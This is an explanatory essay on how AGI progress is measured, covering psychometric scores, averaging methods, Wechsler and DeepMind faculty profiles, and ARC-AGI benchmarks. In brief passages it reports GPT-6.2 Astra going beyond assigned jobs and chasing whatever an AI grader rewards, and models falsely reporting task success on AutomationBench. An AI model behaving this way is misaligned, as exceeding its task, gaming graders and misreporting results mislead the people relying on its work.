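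A memory feature that saves notes about a user and loads them into the next session is harder to classify. The rules require external tools to be switched off, but a developer could argue that the notes are part of the product. About half of the ten points are for remembering things that would fit in a text note, such as a phone number, a procedure or the plot of a story. Most of the rest involve faces, voices, films and diagrams. On a literal reading of the rules, a good note-taking system might earn several points. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably refuse to award those points, because they reject retrieval as a substitute for memory. Burnell and colleagues have more reason to award them, because they would judge the whole system with its tools.

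The stricter view is more convincing for skills than for facts. A person with severe amnesia can look up a phone number in a diary as reliably as anyone else. But a diary won't help them much with recognising a voice, and reading about a new job isn't the same as getting better at it.

The clearest way to earn the points would be continual learning, in which a model changes as it gains experience. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, who described a similar idea in August 2025. They consider continual learning the most uncertain of the remaining gaps. They argue that it would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, whereas ordinary research and engineering could probably close the other gaps.

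Demis Hassabis still called continual learning unsolved in April 2026, and nobody seems to have published a 2026 system's results on these memory tests. If no frontier system has solved it since, the memory score is still zero on the strict reading. Even on the lenient reading, notes alone are unlikely to earn all ten points. The frontier systems of 2026 therefore very probably score below 100%, but how far below is unknown.

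Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with no long-term memory storage can't score more than 90%, so the forecast depends on at least partial success with continual learning.

### How much an average can hide

The total is the arithmetic mean of the ten ability scores, so a strength in one ability can offset a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total.

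Other kinds of mean give more weight to low scores. For ten abilities, the geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the scores. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and it gives low scores even more weight.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Five at 100%, five at 20% | 60% | 45% | 33% |
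| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with 1% for memory storage | 57% | 39% | 9% |
| GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage | 60% | 54% | 49% |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes when the memory storage score rises from 0% to 30%, although a model that remembered even some of its work would be much more useful. The geometric mean is too sensitive, jumping from 0% to 39% when the memory storage score reaches 1%, even though nobody would notice that improvement in memory in practice.

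Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines many such means. With the ten scores written as s₁ to s₁₀, the general formula is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. With the early scores, this lowers GPT-5's result from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

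The formula doesn't work with a score of zero when p is negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. The paper therefore reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the true value is 0%. The combined score is less sensitive to the replacement value, but it still depends on arbitrary choices. With the final scores, GPT-5 gets about 23% by Fourati's method, 22% with a true zero, and 36% if the smallest possible score is 1%. If p runs only from 0 to 1, it gets about 45%.

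Fourati defends the lower figure by comparing it with difficult reasoning benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. Both scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the AGI score and the ARC-AGI-2 score measure different things. If the puzzles had been slightly easier, the match would have disappeared without any change in GPT-5.

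Fourati is right about the more general point that an average can make a system look halfway to AGI when it completely lacks an essential ability. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores for separate abilities. But the choice of mean can't change whether a system counts as AGI, because a system that scores 100% on every ability gets 100% under all of these means. It changes only how far from AGI a system appears to be, and a list of the ten scores shows that better than any single number.

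The score also depends on the number of categories. McGrew's list of 16 abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues follow a later version of the theory and separate them. If they had combined storage and retrieval and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%.

### Models on an adapted Wechsler test

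In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models on adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which clinics use to test people. They turned the questions into written prompts, with images where necessary. Trained clinical psychologists scored the answers. The researchers left out the tasks that require drawing or writing by hand, so they couldn't measure processing speed.

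The average person scores 100 on each index, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The percentiles are in brackets.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 (99th) | 150 (above 99.9th) | 50 (below 0.1st) |
| GPT-4o | 141 (99.7th) | 150 (above 99.9th) | 58 (0.3rd) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 (82nd) | 139 (99.5th) | 50 (below 0.1st) |
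| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 (99.7th) | 145 (99.9th) | 50 (below 0.1st) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 (99th) | 150 (above 99.9th) | 52 (below 0.1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (99.9th) | 145 (99.9th) | 81 (10th) |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues summarise these results as performance above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory, and below the 1st on perceptual reasoning. The exceptions are Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored at the 82nd percentile on verbal comprehension, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached the 10th on perceptual reasoning. All six models are several generations old, so the table is evidence of how uneven a model's abilities can be, not of what the systems of 2026 can do.

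For newer models, the researchers built their own benchmark, with 428 questions in nine subtests that get much harder than the human versions. The latest models they tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The most informative comparison is between two versions of a test in which the model must work out from balanced scales which shapes weigh the same. One version describes the scales in words and the other shows them in a picture.

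| Model | Scales in words | Scales in a picture | Missing part of an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 28% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 69% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 97% | 80% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models' design favours language, and that more data and computing power may not be enough to fix the imbalance. Their results for the latest model suggest otherwise, at least for the scales, where the gap between words and pictures had closed. Scores for spotting the missing part of an image improved more slowly but still reached 80%. The benchmark has no human norms, so these percentages don't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks among people. The study also didn't test Gemini 4 or GPT-6 Astra.

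### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

The two sets of tests give very different results for working memory. GPT-4 Turbo got 150 on the Wechsler index, near the top of the human range, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 2 points out of 10. The Wechsler tasks mostly involve remembering and rearranging numbers and letters, and GPT-4 also got full marks for text in the Hendrycks framework. It lost the other eight points on sounds, images and combinations of the two. The Wechsler designers could leave most of that out because people who are good at remembering digits tend to be good at related tasks, but the same may not be true of language models.

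The same task can also require a different ability from a machine. When people repeat a list of digits backwards, they have to hold the whole list in mind, and the Wechsler version stops at eight digits because hardly anyone can manage more. A language model still has the list in its context window. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on multiple-choice versions with up to 1,600 digits. This shows that it can handle long lists accurately, but not that it has the broad mental capacity that a long digit span suggests in a person.

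Raven's puzzles have the opposite problem, because a model can fail them even if it reasons well. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some visual logic puzzles without changing their logic. The models then did much worse, though people would barely notice the difference. Together with the higher scores on verbal versions, this suggests that the picture version partly measures a model's vision. A low score still shows a weakness, but the developer would need to improve the model's vision, not its logic.

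Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They write that reasoning tests predict people's results on other cognitive tests but may not do the same for AI systems. They therefore don't treat Raven's puzzles as a measure of overall intelligence, and they give every ability the same weight because nobody knows which ones matter most in a machine. They also test many narrow abilities separately, so that a system can less easily use a strength to compensate for a weakness. They recommend rewording the questions to catch memorised answers.

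This is a good defence of the individual scores. If an AI can't remember a conversation from two days ago, it lacks that ability, however different its memory is from a person's. The defence works less well for the total. In CHC theory, general intelligence is a statistical factor that explains why some people do better than others on nearly every test, and adding up ten scores for one machine doesn't measure that factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the psychologists who already had a definition of it. Hendrycks and colleagues did draw on the psychologists' work, but they used its list of abilities without the general factor.

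AI systems may have a general factor of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which various AI abilities rose closely with the computing power used in training. A model trained with more computing power would then tend to be better at most things, as some people are. But GPT-5 scored ten out of ten for mathematics and zero for memory storage, so an ability can fail to improve despite a strong overall trend.

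Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence at all. They argue that tests modelled on Raven's puzzles assume that intelligence is a real property of a model and that a fixed set of tasks can capture it. As evidence, they show that models with higher scores on such tests aren't reliably better at practical tasks or more popular with users. User preference is a doubtful measure, since people may vote for a friendlier answer over a more accurate one, but the results on practical tasks are a fair challenge.

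They propose measuring generality instead, starting with a model's average performance across all the tasks it might face. They would also record how performance changes with difficulty, because a model that fails only the hardest tasks is very different from one that fails a few easy ones. This avoids any claim about what intelligence is, but somebody still has to decide which tasks to include and how often each comes up, which is as hard as deciding what counts as "most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues at least took their list of abilities from a theory that predates the argument about AGI, so no AI company could have chosen it to suit its own model.

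## Google DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework, from March 2026, also has ten abilities, which they call faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly award points for reaching fixed thresholds, whereas Burnell and colleagues would give the same tasks to the system and a sample of people, then record the share of people the system outperforms.

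Unlike the list from CHC theory, this one comes from an AI company. It includes several abilities that AI systems seem to lack or that nobody tests well, so it doesn't obviously favour Google's models.

### Eight basic faculties and two composite ones

Burnell and colleagues drew the faculties from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. The everyday examples below are only illustrations.

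| Faculty | What it covers | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sounds and text | Reading a street sign |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Pronouncing a name clearly |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Following one voice in a noisy room |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Picking up a card game by watching |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | Remembering to buy milk |
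| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Working out who must have the keys |
| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking | Rechecking a sum that looks wrong |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habits, switching tasks | Taking a new route to work instead of the usual one |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | Fixing a leaking tap |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding to them | Noticing that a guest wants to leave |

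The first eight faculties are basic. Problem solving and social cognition are composite, because they combine several of the others. Fixing a tap, for example, is a problem that requires a person to see where the water comes from, remember how taps work, plan the repair and carry it out.

Burnell and colleagues leave creativity off the list because the quality of a new idea is hard to judge objectively. They also exclude a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. A system could match people on all ten faculties and still take reckless risks, so they want separate tests for propensities.

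### From test scores to a profile

The protocol has three stages. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, give people the same tasks under the same conditions, and then rank the system among those people.

Each task should isolate one faculty, so that a failure shows what went wrong. The tasks should be held out and range in difficulty from easy for people to the limits of human ability. Their format should also vary, because the quirks of one format, such as multiple choice, can raise or lower a score. The people compared with AI systems are a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

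To get one score per faculty, testers could simply average the results of its tasks. Burnell and colleagues think a more sophisticated method might work better, such as item response theory, which estimates ability while allowing for how difficult each task is. The score then becomes a percentile, the share of the human sample that the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles:

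- A system below the median on one or more faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real situations.
- A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample and will probably do well in many real situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range. Testers would still need to look further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full extent of human ability.

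They don't label any of these profiles "AGI", but they write that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence.

Suppose testers compare an invented system, Wren, with 1,000 adults:

| Faculty | People Wren outperforms | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 610 | 61 |
| Generation | 880 | 88 |
| Attention | 720 | 72 |
| Learning | 570 | 57 |
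| Memory | 930 | 93 |
| Reasoning | 950 | 95 |
| Metacognition | 380 | 38 |
| Executive functions | 640 | 64 |
| Problem solving | 970 | 97 |
| Social cognition | 760 | 76 |

Wren's average percentile is 74, but its metacognition score alone puts it among the systems with significant weaknesses. It solves harder problems than 97% of people but detects its own mistakes less often than most people do. A firm could still use Wren for work that somebody checks.

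This rule prevents a strength in one faculty from hiding a weakness in another, which was the main problem with the psychometric total. The same thing can still happen within a faculty. Memory, for instance, includes both knowledge of the world and recall of particular events, so a system that knew a great deal of history could get a high memory score even if it forgot every conversation.

A rule that requires a system to be above the median on all ten faculties also needs very precise tests. Suppose a system truly meets that standard, but each test has a 10% chance of wrongly placing it below the median. If the errors are independent, the system will score below the median on at least one faculty about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Burnell and colleagues ask testers to report the uncertainty of every score, which would at least make such mistakes visible.

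The paper's description of the above-median profile is also slightly too generous. A system at the median on every faculty matches or beats half of the sample on each one, but that half is made up of different people each time, so the system matches or beats less than half of the sample on all ten. The description of the 99th percentile is easier to defend. At most 1% of people beat such a system on any one faculty, so at most 10% beat it on at least one, and it matches or beats at least 90% of people on all ten.

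### Perception and generation

The best recent evidence on perception comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The questions come in families of four that share the same logic but differ in wording, objects or layout. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts.

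*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of individual answers correct and 92.4% of families passed. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%. If Astra's errors fell at random, it would pass only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70), so its errors must cluster in a few families, about ten of the 136.

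Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects another 23%. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text, which suggests that the models often misread the picture before they reason about it.

Faisal reports that four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on the same measure. Its lead is more impressive because the selection of questions favored the raters. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models had failed it at least once in four attempts and at least three of the four raters had answered it correctly. Still, four raters are far too few to calculate a percentile, and the overall average doesn't show whether Astra also beat them on the image questions.

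The exam doesn't cover hearing, which is also part of perception. For text, Burnell and colleagues set their own minimum, which is that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They point out that AI systems take in text differently from people, which helps explain why these systems have trouble with spelling.

Generation concerns how well a system produces an output once it has decided what to produce. For written language, Burnell and colleagues list correct grammar and suitable word choice. A model could therefore score very well on generation and still write as badly as Zvi thinks AIs do, because having something worth writing depends on other faculties. The clearest success is in code, including the computer-checkable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. In other media, agents had mixed results on the Remote Labor Index.

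The faculty also includes motor control. Burnell and colleagues do not specify a scoring method, so it is unclear whether a chatbot without a body would lose points or could compensate with excellent speech.

### Attention and executive functions

Attention here means the psychological faculty, not the "attention" mechanism inside language models. It includes how much a system can focus on at once, how well it ignores distractions, and whether it notices an unexpected change. Burnell and colleagues list it among the areas with large gaps in testing, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

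Gemini 3.1 Pro's perfect results on long lists of digits suggest a very large capacity, at least for text. Claude Haiku 4.5 did far worse on AutomationBench, which includes irrelevant records and misleading names, than on simple office tasks without them. This is some evidence of distractibility, but the harder tasks also had rules that overrode other rules, so the drop can't be due to distraction alone. A proper test of attention would add distractions and keep the rest of the task the same.

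Executive functions include setting goals, planning, switching between tasks, resolving conflicts between goals, and holding back habitual responses. Psychologists also count working memory among them. One category of Humanity's First Exam, with 52 questions, comes close to testing whether a model can hold back a habitual response. The model gets a strict rule that conflicts with how it would normally answer, like a person asked to describe a dog without using the letter "e".

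AutomationBench tests something closer to everyday planning, and GPT-6 Astra failed more than half of its tasks. METR's time horizons also depend on planning, since an agent can't finish a week of programming without it. Neither result gives a percentile among ordinary adults. METR compares the agents it tests with skilled professionals, and most adults couldn't do the programming tasks however well they plan, so a system that fails half of those tasks might still plan better than the median adult.

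thezvi reports that "mission creep" is common with GPT-6.2 Astra, meaning that it goes beyond the job it was given. This could be a weakness in keeping to a goal. It could also be a propensity, because he adds that the model is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will reward. On that explanation, a test of executive functions might show no weakness at all.

### Metacognition and calibration

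Metacognition involves knowing one's own abilities, monitoring one's own thinking, and using both to adjust one's approach. The easiest part to measure is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers and is 90% confident in each, about 90 should be right. If only 60 are, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

A useful test has to check both calibration and whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reported confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

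*AwarenessBench* (2026) divides awareness into 15 functions and tests calibration with questions from two existing exams for experts, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The questions are suitably hard, but developers can train models on published questions, and high confidence is justified when a model has memorised the answer. The benchmark also includes a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess people's metacognition. This is a doubtful measure for a language model, which was trained on many descriptions of how people think and can give a sensible answer about its own thinking without being able to observe it.

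*The Korea Times* gave AI tools the mathematics and English reading questions from South Korea's new university entrance exam (*It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, 2026), and the results give a small example of both good and bad monitoring. The free version of ChatGPT marked 12 of its 46 mathematics answers as unconfirmed and got 32 of the other 34 right, so its confidence in those was justified. Perplexity sensibly left out two questions because it couldn't read a chart and a graph. But it answered a geometry question wrongly and only later stated that it had not completed a reliable calculation.

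The evidence from work tasks is less favourable, because models falsely reported success on AutomationBench. People also overestimate how well they have done, so these reports don't prove that the models are below the human median. To find out, testers would have to give office workers the same tasks and ask them whether they had succeeded.

### Reasoning and problem solving

Burnell and colleagues count deduction, induction, analogy, basic mathematics and the search for the best explanation as reasoning, but typically not automatic pattern matching. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with their principle that the framework covers what a system can do, not how it does it. Under that principle, two systems that give the same answers would get the same score, even if only one of them reasoned.

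Varying a question's objects and wording helps to some extent to distinguish reasoning from memorization, because a system that has only learned what a familiar puzzle looks like should do worse on the variations. Humanity's First Exam uses families of such variations, and only 27% of the wrong answers came from outside visual perception. Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-perfect results on the balance-scale puzzles also suggest strong reasoning, but they can't be converted to a percentile without human norms.

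The best-known test of problem solving is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which was designed to be harder than popular exams because leading models already scored over 90% on them. It has 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, more than 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed, and each question has a clear answer that is hard to find quickly on the internet. systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* describes a private set of questions in addition to the public ones. If a model does much better on the public set, it has probably been trained too closely on those questions.

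Burnell and colleagues cite the exam as a useful existing benchmark, but it isn't much help in building a profile. A chemist who can answer some of the chemistry questions could answer few in most other subjects, and a typical adult could answer almost none in any subject. A system that scores 20% would probably outperform almost everyone in a representative sample of adults, as would one that scores 90%. Scores can be used to compare how much AI systems know, but not to distinguish the 99th percentile of ordinary adults from the best specialists in each field. The exam also tests a lot of knowledge, which belongs to the memory faculty.

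The Korean entrance exam is a better match for the human sample, because most people who take it are finishing upper secondary school. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 questions correctly and estimated that it had needed less than five minutes. Anthropic had released the model before the exam took place, so the questions couldn't have been in its training data. The newspaper didn't run a controlled comparison, and its test left out the listening section. Even so, a perfect score suggests the model would rank near the top of the sample in school mathematics and reading.

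The exam covers methods that students have practised for years. To solve a new kind of problem, they also need fluid reasoning, the ability to find and use an unfamiliar pattern. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a contest on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, with a private test set and a human study. People solved every puzzle without prior training, so each one is possible for a person, but this doesn't show what a typical adult would score on the whole set. The winning entry of 2025 scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle, which is weak evidence of what the frontier systems of 2026 can do with larger budgets.

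Burnell and colleagues also count discovering new knowledge as problem solving. The systems of 2026 far exceed the typical adult at this. Besides the Riemann proof, Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But problem solving also includes common sense about time, space, and cause and effect, and models still make elementary mistakes about these.

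### Social cognition

To respond well in social situations, a system has to read social cues, work out what other people believe and want, and have skills such as cooperation, negotiation and persuasion. Burnell and colleagues also count deception among these skills, although they recognise that it could be harmful.

The strongest result is for persuasion. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI beat debate champions and canvassers, who are probably far more persuasive than the median adult. AI would therefore rank very high on this one skill in a representative sample of adults.

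*AwarenessBench* covers a wider range, including people's perspectives, implied meanings, social customs and social cues. A good score on such questions wouldn't show that a system can use the ability in practice. Thezvi's complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra misjudges what users want is about practical use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to accept part of the criticism when he wrote that the company had more work to do on "making the models nice to work with". A test of practical use would have to give the system vague requests from real people and then ask those people whether they got what they wanted.

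| Faculty | Main evidence | Human baseline | Held out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Humanity's First Exam | Four raters | 432 of 544 questions |
| Generation | Code, freelance projects | Professionals, for the projects | No dedicated test |
| Attention | Digit lists, office tasks with distractions | None | No dedicated test |
| Metacognition | *AwarenessBench*, false reports of success | None for the false reports | No, *AwarenessBench* reuses published questions for calibration |
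| Executive functions | AutomationBench, one category of Humanity's First Exam | Four raters, for the exam only | Mostly, for the exam |
| Reasoning | Text questions in Humanity's First Exam | Four raters | Mostly |
| Problem solving | Korean entrance exam | Students could provide one | Yes, the exam was new |
| Problem solving | Humanity's Last Exam | None from typical adults | A separate private set exists |
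| Social cognition | Persuasion study | Debate champions and canvassers | No fixed answers to memorise |

The remaining two faculties are learning and memory. For both, the main open question is whether a system can retain what it learned during a session once that session ends.

### The competition for missing tests

Google DeepMind tried to fill some of the gaps with a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Burnell and colleagues invited people to design tests for the five faculties where they saw the greatest need: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June. The $200,000 in prizes was divided into $10,000 for each of the two best entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

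Lothian (2026) writes in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* that entrants had to solve a problem with general benchmarks, which mix recall with reasoning. A high score on them doesn't show whether a model worked out an answer or recognised it from its training data. Lothian entered the executive functions track. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon reports that he and a partner won a prize in the same track. They also entered a test of metacognition, the subject that first interested him.

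The competition produced at least some new tests, but a winning entry isn't necessarily ready for the protocol. One month is little time to design a test and recruit a representative sample of adults. Entrants who explain their tests in public also have to keep the questions private, or future models may train on them. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey from July, still describes metacognition as under-represented among benchmarks.

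In November Google started another competition, which Kelly (2026) announced together with the exam in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Faisal reports that it offers $50,000 for everyday questions that current models get wrong and runs until 15 December. The competition should produce more examples of weaknesses, but a collection of questions that models fail can't show how a model compares with people overall.

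A full profile of a real system probably doesn't exist yet. The three profiles in the framework paper are hypothetical, and in March Burnell and colleagues considered existing benchmarks insufficient for producing reliable profiles. Tests since then have used different models and different groups of people, so their results can't simply be combined into one profile covering all ten faculties. On the available evidence, the best systems would rank near the top for mathematical problem solving and persuasion. Their ranks for attention, metacognition and executive functions are unknown, and a below-median rank in just one faculty would put them in the same group as Wren.

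Even a complete profile of a system's cognitive abilities wouldn't establish how well it does real work. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with people. They acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links, and they want systems tested on actual work as well as on cognitive tasks.

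### Testing the model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because developers are secretive. A modern system can also search the web, run programs and call other AI systems, and these parts may be inseparable from the model. The human brain also consists of different systems that work together, and we measure a person's intelligence without removing any of them.

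They concede that the harness then changes the measured intelligence. Suppose Wren's developer adds a second model that checks every answer and sends back the doubtful ones. Wren's metacognition score rises from the 38th percentile to the 55th. Wren is now above the median on all ten faculties, although its main model is the same. Changes of this size are realistic, since the choice of harness made a large difference to Claude Opus 4.7's score on Agents' Last Exam.

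For Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, Kelly and colleagues gave each model a single prompt, without web search or code, so that the results would reflect the model alone. The two papers differ on this even though Burnell, Kelly and their colleague Orhan Firat worked on both. Testing the model alone makes it easier to find out why it fails, but may understate what a finished product can do, because a system with image tools could enlarge part of a picture before counting the objects in it.

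The Korean exam shows how tools can complicate a comparison with people. Claude Opus 5.5 received garbled formulas, so it converted the pages into images and read the formulas there. For two probability questions with many possible combinations, it wrote Python code to go through them all and check its answers, whereas a student in the exam hall has to count by hand. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI system, but the result would then also depend on how many of those people can program. They offer no general rule for such cases and expect testers to decide separately for each test.

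## Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI-3 results

A percentile rank shows how well a system performs compared with people, but not how much practice it needed. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring new skills, taking into account both how much practice a system needed and what it knew at the start. Both matter because developers can improve a system's performance by training it on examples or by building in expert knowledge. With unlimited training examples or built-in knowledge, a system could be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still fail at a new one.

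Suppose two students get the same mark in a Portuguese exam. One already spoke Spanish and took lessons for two years. The other spoke only Korean and took lessons for six months. They are now equally skilled, but the second student learned much more efficiently.

### The definition as a formula

For a single task, and leaving out some averaging, Chollet's formula amounts to

I = V × G / (P + E)

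- I is the intelligence the system shows on the task.
- V is the value of the level of skill it reaches.
- G is the generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the task differs from what the system has prepared for.
- P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system had at the start.
- E is experience, the relevant information it received while learning.

A system's overall intelligence is its average score over a range of tasks. Suppose, in invented units, that a person and a program reach the same skill (V = 1) on tasks of equal difficulty (G = 60) with the same priors (P = 20). If the person needs 10 units of experience and the program needs 580, the person scores 2 and the program scores 0.1.

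Nobody can calculate this score for GPT-6 Astra. Chollet defines the terms with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and there is no general method for finding that length. The formula also has no threshold for AGI, and as *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out, it makes generality a matter of degree. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, adds a threshold by defining AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

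*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. This seems reasonable, since a doctor who works out a difficult diagnosis from what she already knows is using her intelligence without acquiring a skill.

Chollet's definition also gives less weight to success in mathematics than most other definitions. According to the foundation's paper on its latest benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and get exact feedback on their answers, whereas people can reason in fields they know little about. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis meets both conditions, because a computer could check each step. But the model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, so training data alone doesn't explain the result.

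### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark together with his definition. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds, up from 30 in the first version. By late November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

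The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on puzzles like the benchmark's. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on millions of the results. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt never mentioned it. The model had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training, but this doesn't show how much its score depended on them.

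### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and plan how to reach it. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

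Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers assumed only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go".

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also wanted every game to be new. To compare two games, they checked whether one program could solve both with at most half the code of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Automated players then pressed keys at random for up to a million steps to confirm that nobody could win the later levels by luck.

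The benchmark has 25 public demonstration games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and keeps the other 55 for its contest. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize paid members of the public to try candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 games. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions. A game could enter the benchmark if at least two of the ten completed every level.

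ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline for each level also excludes anyone who gave up before finishing it. ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by how many actions they used and takes the middle count, or the higher of the middle two.

Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, claims that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the official gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but its estimate is more plausible than Alberto's because a person who matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gives up gets only 40%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*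 describes the reference group as ordinary humans facing a new puzzle, but a score of 100% is well above what an ordinary tester achieved.

### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level the system completes, it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took. Only moves in the game count, so the system can think for as long as it likes. Because the ratio is squared, a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. At five times the baseline it would get 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt there.

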